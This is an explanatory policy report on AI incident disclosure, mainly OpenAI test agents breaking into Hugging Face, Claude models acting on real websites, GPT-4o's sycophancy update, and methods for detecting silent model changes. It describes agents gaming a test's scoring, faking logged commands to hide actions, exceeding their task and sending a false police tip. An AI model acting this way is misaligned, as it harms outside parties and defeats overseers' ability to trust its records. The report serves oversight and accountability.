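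| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service; OpenAI took it offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | It cut off an intruder |
| 16 July | The public | An autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face, but not whose it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
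| 20 or 21 July, if its officials are right | The European Commission | OpenAI told it privately about the incident |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models had done it |
| 22 July at the latest | A member of the US Congress | The public facts, which Representative Jay Obernolte cited in calling for a better-resourced federal testing body |
| 5 August | Security specialists at the Black Hat conference | Agents had used such message boards since May |
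| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's full account and the findings of outside investigators |

Hugging Face warned the public four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. In the notice, Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It began to suspect its own agents only after a 19 July alert about a separate attack, this one on OpenAI's systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

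OpenAI concedes in the report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Outsiders could not have pointed this out at the time, because OpenAI had told them nothing about the May and June warnings.

It is less clear what US authorities heard, and when. *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026) reported Obernolte's remarks the day after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions contacting Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the compromised software, but doesn't mention notifying a US agency. OpenAI may have done so in confidence.

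Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. But in a story carried by Euronext, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. They could both be right, since the Commission may not have told Parliament. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice, which is enough time to prepare for journalists' questions but too little to investigate.

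Private notice also differs from a formal incident report, which must cover set points and meet a deadline. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no such report on an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI did file one after its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found that incident and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it.

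Part of the difficulty is that the law on unreleased models is disputed, and the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says a provider's duties last from the start of pre-training until the model is retired. The Commission has a stronger case on Sol, which OpenAI sells, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

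### What the investigators received

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

| | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators lacked |
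|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Time to read most of the material themselves |
| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; exact times for most actions; transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI itself |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, and about $400,000 worth of free use | The research model that ran about 95% of the agents |
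| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to assess how the company had handled the incident |
| Questions | Seven, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions | Whether the safeguards worked; how far the intrusion went; how training had produced the behaviour |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of the work | The final say on other non-public details; a copy of OpenAI's report before publication |

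OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so the investigators could describe the break-in in detail but could not judge whether the company should have prevented it.

The extra visits made a large difference. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent.

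Several of the main findings depend on material that only OpenAI had. Hugging Face could examine what the intruders had done to its servers, and it published a 23-page report in late July (Fortune, 2026), but it could not see why they had done it. In its post about the incident, OpenAI said the model had looked for secret information it could use to cheat on the test. The investigators concluded more specifically, from the agents' written reasoning, that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. They also found in the same transcripts that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

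This distinction affects which fix would work. A company that believed its agents were after the answers might only hide the answers better, which would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scoring system.

### Who could change the report

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some figures and context on how the research model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts, marked the paraphrases, and stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

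That statement is worth copying because it lets readers tell whether a redaction removed a trade secret or a finding. Readers can rely on it only if the investigators are also free to say when a redaction does matter, which the agreement appears to have allowed here.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates and questions, reviewed the text, and will decide whether to admit anyone next time. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. The report provides good evidence about the agents but very little about OpenAI's management.

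Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had Sol read most of them, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, Sol summarised an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was deceptive. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could have run an open model on its own computers.

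### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, became public mostly because the company went back through its records. It began reviewing transcripts of its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and a week later disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress said the earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. They accused Anthropic of withholding information they had requested, and asked it to publish a complete timeline and all of METR's findings from a planned review.

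On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and in-house work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

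In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The harm was tiny compared with the Hugging Face break-in, but the police were in some ways in a worse position. Hugging Face has a security team that noticed the intruder. A false tip of this kind looks like any other, so a detective would have no reason to call an AI company. When the victim can't discover the cause, disclosure depends entirely on the developer's own checks.

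Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that outsiders might never have found. But keeping transcripts achieved little while nobody read them. A weekly automated search for visits to unapproved websites might have eliminated most of the three-month delay in finding the April incident, though it would also have raised some false alarms.

### Records an outsider would need

According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies after the July break-ins to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. An in-depth investigation is possible only if the company kept the right records before anyone knew there would be one.

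An exact **model version**, in a form that still runs, lets investigators repeat the event with one thing changed. For example, they could give the same agents a solvable task and see whether the agents still try to cheat. This is worth testing because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Nobody could try this in August because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That caution is understandable after an escape, but the company kept the weights, so it could still allow such experiments later on computers with no outside connection.

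The **prompts** must include everything the agents read, as well as their first instructions. OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness in its target, so it did not ask for an attack on Hugging Face. Many agents then received assignments from other agents on the message board. Someone with only the original prompts would not have known where the plan came from.

A record of **tool permissions** shows what each agent could reach, which login it used and which filters were off. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal software service. If 1,000 agents share a login, a log that records only the login cannot show which of them did the damage. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July.

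Finally, investigators need timestamped **logs** of what the agents did, stored where the agents cannot alter them. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 actions. Some transcripts had gaps, and more than 7% contained faked results, because agents had learned to make one command appear in the record while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would be harder to spot.

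Outsiders who have two separate records of the same events can compare them to estimate how much is missing. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But with a sample of 100, even if they had found a match for every message, up to 3% of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, or about 1,900, could have been missing from the transcripts at 95% confidence. The agents also used other channels, which this method doesn't cover.

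Juniper shows how one missing record can make the others less useful. Suppose that on Friday it uses its new web search to send a false tip of its own. Its developer has kept the conversation, the prompt and the permissions, but no record of which model handled the request. A third of Friday's questions went to the smaller model, so an investigator who reruns the request on the main model has a one-in-three chance of testing the wrong one, and might clear a system that had nothing to do with the tip.

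Complete logs of a public chatbot would include millions of private conversations, so a company has good reason to delete them sooner. This privacy concern hardly applies to internal tests, which involve no customers. Companies should keep full records of these tests for at least a year, because Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident.

### California's lawsuit

The investigators did not examine what OpenAI's managers knew before the attack, but a court may. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Whether it was foreseeable depends heavily on the warnings of May, June and early July, which the public so far knows only from OpenAI's description.

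OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The company outlines a defence in its August report, describing the agents' actions as unintended and the test environment as isolated, with several layers of security. But it also says that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which raises the question of why it ran a hacking test without them. The company answers that tests with safeguards on would not measure a model's full abilities. That is a fair reason to let the model attempt an attack, but a monitor that only watched and raised an alarm need not have changed the score.

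In an American civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other. California could ask for the 27 June alert, the messages among staff who decided to let the test continue, and the reasons for restarting on 7 July. The public might not see all of this material, because a judge can seal trade secrets and many cases settle before trial.

The suit could also make companies less candid. OpenAI volunteered that staff had declined to stop the test in June, and California can now use that. Another company's lawyers might advise leaving such a detail out. One answer is to require the same chronology from every developer after a serious incident, so that a company that publishes its mistakes is no worse off than those that would have kept quiet.

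## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and other unannounced changes

In May 2025, OpenAI published a frank account of its mistake in releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had not announced the update, which was a routine adjustment to a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates models like GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT. Sycophancy means excessive flattery and agreement. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April the company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data, and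 one of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests and did well in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, so this one probably shared a weakness with the training. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, so a chatbot that encourages a well-meaning person's bad idea could pass them easily.

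Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its researchers were studying related problems. It relied on the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one of them pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it wrote. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, a user could have talked to three different systems called GPT-4o: the new weights, the new weights with an edited prompt, and the old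 weights.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle", and it admitted that it had put too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the second.

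The company has kept the promise at least once. In February 2026 it announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). One announcement does not rule out silent updates in between. And an announcement in April 2025 would have told users when the model changed, but it would have described an improved personality, because OpenAI did not yet know about the flattery.

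### Grok's edited instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, misbehaved three times in 2025 because of changes to its system prompt, not its weights. In February an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a rogue employee and reversed the change when users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the version that replies to posts on X, and Grok began making claims about violence against white South Africans. Chauvin and colleagues list a third incident, which xAI blamed on a bad update.

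After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised a change log. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the May edit had got around the existing review.

Publishing the prompts lets anyone read the approved instructions and object to them, but it does not prove that the live service uses them. Somebody who can bypass a review can presumably bypass publication too. If xAI had already been publishing its prompts on 14 May, the public copy might well have looked harmless while Grok followed the altered one. Readers could still have used the public copy to rule out the approved prompt as the cause.

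### Comparing GPT-4 with itself

Outsiders have been trying to measure such changes since at least 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions through its API at the time, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

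| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programming problems: code that worked exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions: direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several sources: exact answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
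| US medical exam: correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prime-number result drew the most attention. The drop was even larger in the first version of the paper, from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. The reply concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the paper had no evidence of lost ability.

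Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. This doesn't fully answer the criticism. They drew the numbers at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 91%. This shortcut would have failed on all the composites in the reply, because none had factors below 30.

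The row on programming also supports the reply. GPT-4's June version added formatting marks that stopped its code from running, but the code itself was correct more often than before. The June version still failed for a company whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program. Customers therefore need to hear about changes in behaviour even when the model's abilities are intact, while a regulator worried about weapons or hacking mainly needs to know about abilities.

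### Testing whether two services run the same model

Exam questions can only reveal changes in what they measure. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether a service's answers could have come from a trusted copy of the model by comparing the text itself.

The tester sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the service, several times each, and then compares the answers in pairs. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester averages the similarity within the copy's answers (*S*₁₁), within the service's answers (*S*₂₂) and between the two sets (*S*₁₂), and calculates

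*D* = *S*₁₁ + *S*₂₂ − 2*S*₁₂

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and *D* should be close to zero.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" twice and the service answers "the dog sat" twice. Answers within each set match at all three positions, and answers from different sets match at two, so *D* = 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester recalculates *D* for all six ways of dividing the four answers into two sets of two. Two of them restore the original division and give 2, while the other four give −1. A value as high as 2 therefore turns up by chance a third of the time, so four answers are too few to show that the service differs from the trusted copy.

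Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers each. They tried the test on models they had altered by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated). The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper declares this interest, and the team published its code and data so others could check the work.

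The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can have only if the weights are public. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders can compare today's answers with last month's, but they can't tell whether last month's answers came from the version the company described.

### Cheaper tests and harder cases

At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, monitoring one endpoint hourly with Gao and colleagues' method would cost about $146 a year. Chauvin and colleagues cut this to 14 cents. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

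Researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. None of the 37 was on OpenAI's own endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold these values, which can reveal part of a model's architecture.

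*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only ordinary text. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. Suppose Juniper, at its least random setting, begins its reply to one such prompt with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. Even a tiny change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which Juniper always starts with the same word. If the weights had not changed, three replies to one prompt would all begin alike a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening for every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

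The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint.

A provider trying to hide a change could recognise the unusual prompts that testers use and send only those to the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with requests that resemble ordinary traffic. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools an AI agent chooses, because small changes to a prompt rarely alter those choices. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

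A provider could also send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. This is difficult to detect because honest providers also add their own system prompts and adjust the randomness of answers, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that two earlier tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate these differences.

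Its own test measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 comparisons, and it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model at most 6.9% of the time. But it had no power to detect substitution in one comparison, which involved the kind of swap a provider might be tempted to make. The cheaper model there was an earlier release of the same size from the same family, running on its developer's own platform.

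Any of these methods might detect a change, but they don't show whether the new version flatters people, refuses more often or helps with weapons. They also work mainly on APIs, while most people use chatbots through a website or app.

### How many questions it takes

To find out what has changed, a tester has to ask about something in particular, often many times. Suppose Juniper answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly in one version and 85% in the next. A standard formula gives the number of questions *n* that each version must answer:

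*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With rates of 0.90 and 0.85,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683

With 200 questions for each version, the tester would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing the fall. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce the number of questions needed, but a customer who checks a dozen favourite prompts after an update will usually miss a fall of this size.

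Suppose that Juniper gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests, and an update doubles the rate. The same formula gives about 235,000 requests for each version, over 340 times as many. A tester would need about 30,000 requests to the old version just to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. Somebody would have to check the answers, and the provider might well block the account long before the test was finished. To test for rare dangerous behaviour, testers therefore need deeper access or a good idea of which prompts are likely to trigger it.

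The GPT-4o update shows that numbers are not enough either. The flattery was common enough for users to notice within days. A few hundred well-chosen conversations would probably have exposed it before release, but OpenAI had no test for it.

### Whether the law would have required a disclosure

None of the EU or California rules applied in April 2025. If they had, the GPT-4o update would probably have triggered two of the four main disclosure duties, but the public would not have learned about the flattery from either.

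OpenAI would probably have had to revise its answers on the EU's Model Documentation Form, assuming it treated the update as another version of the model. The update involved new training and a new use of customers' ratings, and the form covers both training and data. But the form is not public, and it has no field for a chatbot's manner.

OpenAI probably would not have needed a new Safety and Security Model Report at launch. Its tests looked good, and the testers' doubts about tone would hardly have been reasonable grounds to believe that the update had "materially undermined" the case for the model's safety. By Sunday the argument for a new report was stronger, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that encourages self-starvation could plausibly endanger public health, but OpenAI was already preparing to withdraw the update.

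California's SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a new transparency report for the update. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o's training passed the law's computing threshold. Even if it did, the company could have decided for itself whether the update counted as a "substantially modified version", and it expected only a subtle change.

AB 2013, California's training-data law, has the most suitable trigger because it requires documentation when fine-tuning "materially changes" how a system performs. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to post documentation before the release, but its current notice is so general that a new one could have been identical.

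A useful disclosure would have been even less likely for the Grok edits, since they involved no new training or data. xAI also could not have given notice of a change it had not authorised.

A better trigger would depend on how the service behaves. For example, a developer could run a fixed set of tests on every update, including tests for flattery and for answers to people in distress, and publish a notice if any result changed by more than a set amount. These tests would miss problems nobody thought to test for, so users' complaints and testers' doubts should count as triggers too. Regulators could also approve certain changes in advance, as they do for some medical devices.

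### What each remedy would miss

Four remedies could make changes easier to detect or investigate. The table applies them to the GPT-4o update, the Grok edit of May 2025, faults in the software that served Claude, and a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for some requests.

| Remedy | GPT-4o update | Grok's edited prompt | Claude's software faults | Cheaper model for some requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
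| Dated, fixed version | API customers can stay on the old version; ChatGPT users cannot | No help if the date covers only the weights | No help, because the weights stayed the same | No help if the provider breaks its word |
| Public change log | Users learn the date, but not about the flattery | An unauthorised editor is unlikely to add an entry | The company cannot log a fault it has not noticed | A dishonest provider leaves it out |
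| Fingerprint of the weights | Shows that the weights changed, but not how | Shows no change | Shows no change | Helps only if the provider must prove which weights produced each answer |
| Retained copy | Auditors can measure flattery before and after | Works if the copy includes the prompt | Works if the copy includes the serving software | Works if the copy includes the smaller model and the routing rules |

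Dated model versions seem to work fairly well for API customers. Willison (2023) reported an OpenAI employee's assurance that models in the API were "static", and noted that it did not cover ChatGPT. Monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues supports the employee's assurance. They tracked OpenAI's dated August 2024 version of GPT-4o for about six months in 2025 and detected no change.

But a date on the weights does not show when the software that runs them changes. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, an upgrade to that software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic describes three infrastructure bugs that summer and admits that early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

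Fixed versions also keep their faults, so a customer who stays on an old one to avoid surprises may miss a repair to its safeguards. Companies eventually retire old versions anyway. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which is too short for much research.

**Change logs** take little work to keep and are the most useful of the four to ordinary customers. Willison (2023) called the lack of release notes possibly "the biggest story" in the argument over GPT-4. A log also has to be easy to find. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), when users complained in April 2026 that Claude had got worse, Anthropic pointed to a post on X from 6 March about Claude Code's reasoning settings. Few customers would look there for the cause of a fault. A good entry would give the date, the part of the service that changed, the reason, the tests that were rerun and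 their results. If the details would help attackers, as with a filter's new threshold, the public entry could record only that the filter had changed.

A company can safely publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights file, a short code that identifies the file without revealing anything useful about the weights. But this doesn't prove that the service is running the same file. Proofs attached to each answer could establish that, but they are slow to produce. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Faster methods exist, but the provider has to cooperate.

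**Retained copies** would be the most useful to auditors, who could run new tests on an old version. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day, so keeping at least one previous version is clearly practical. If the company also kept the April version, an auditor could still measure how much more it flattered people than the earlier one did. The auditor could not recreate every user's experience, because OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, and a retained copy should not include millions of private histories, but the auditor could reasonably use invented histories instead.

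Each stored copy is also another target for thieves, and keeping one after every small change would be expensive. A rule that covered only versions with a Model Report would be cheaper, but it would probably have missed the April update. Companies could instead keep every version that reached a large share of users, for perhaps a year, and keep the small files (prompts, settings and routing rules) for much longer.

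Regulators could also use outside monitoring to check providers' logs. Checking 1,000 endpoints every hour would cost about $520 a year, or 52 cents per endpoint, not counting staff. If the monitor detected a change that a provider's log did not mention, the regulator could ask the provider about a specific date. Companies would also need to give the regulator similar access to their consumer apps, because a monitor that watched only the API could have missed the April 2025 change to ChatGPT.

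## Medical devices: approving changes to an AI model in advance

A regulator that relies on change logs or outside monitoring usually learns of an update after customers have it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve an update to a medical device that uses AI before the manufacturer has built the update. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the scores required to pass them. If the FDA accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can release any update that follows the plan without asking again.

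### Why the FDA needed a new method

Manufacturers normally have to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. They only have to record smaller changes in their own files. This works well enough for a pump that stays the same for years. But a model that reads X-rays might improve every few months as new images arrive, and its manufacturer would have to keep filing submissions or leave patients with an outdated model.

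The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The details below come from the FDA's December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts.

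The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to have it seized.

### The three parts of a plan

The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes, so a plan for "general improvements" would not qualify. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, or to accept images from additional scanners. For each change, it explains the reason, how often it expects to update the device, whether software or staff will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

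The **modification protocol** covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original catches small drops in performance that would each pass alone but add up over several versions.

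If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It can test the change again if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. Suppose one update lets a skin-lesion program accept photographs from a new phone, and another retrains the model on photographs from the old phone. Each might be safe by itself, but the retrained model could do badly on the new phone's photographs.

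| | When the FDA authorises the plan | When the manufacturer makes a planned change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The full plan, including test methods and pass marks | No new submission; a summary of the change if the manufacturer later files for something else |
| Users | A label stating that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use | An updated label with the change, current performance and relevant data |
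| Public | A summary of the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, without trade secrets | Normally no new FDA summary, because there is no new submission |

Users therefore get more timely information than the regulator does. The FDA doesn't intend to review a planned change again, so it depends on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

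One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes of instability it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

The guidance leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. It tests the new version on *n* episodes, finds a detection rate of *p*, and calculates the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

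*L* = *p* − 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If the new version detects 893 of 1,000 episodes, *L* is about 87.4%. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update, change the label and tell users. If the new version detects only 880, *L* is about 86.0% and the update fails, however few false alarms it gives. A good model can also fail if the test is small. Detecting 179 of 200 episodes is a slightly better rate than 893 of 1,000, but *L* is only about 85.3%.

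In another version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Meeting the performance limit does not remove this requirement, since the limit applies only to the task the FDA has already reviewed.

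Manufacturers have used such plans for real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). In subgroups of patients, it also had to perform no worse than the previous version by more than a set margin.

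### How common the plans are, and what the public can read

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The final guidance came out only that December, so the share may have risen since. The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), but the 2024 percentage may not hold for all of them. The number of plans also doesn't show how many manufacturers have used them.

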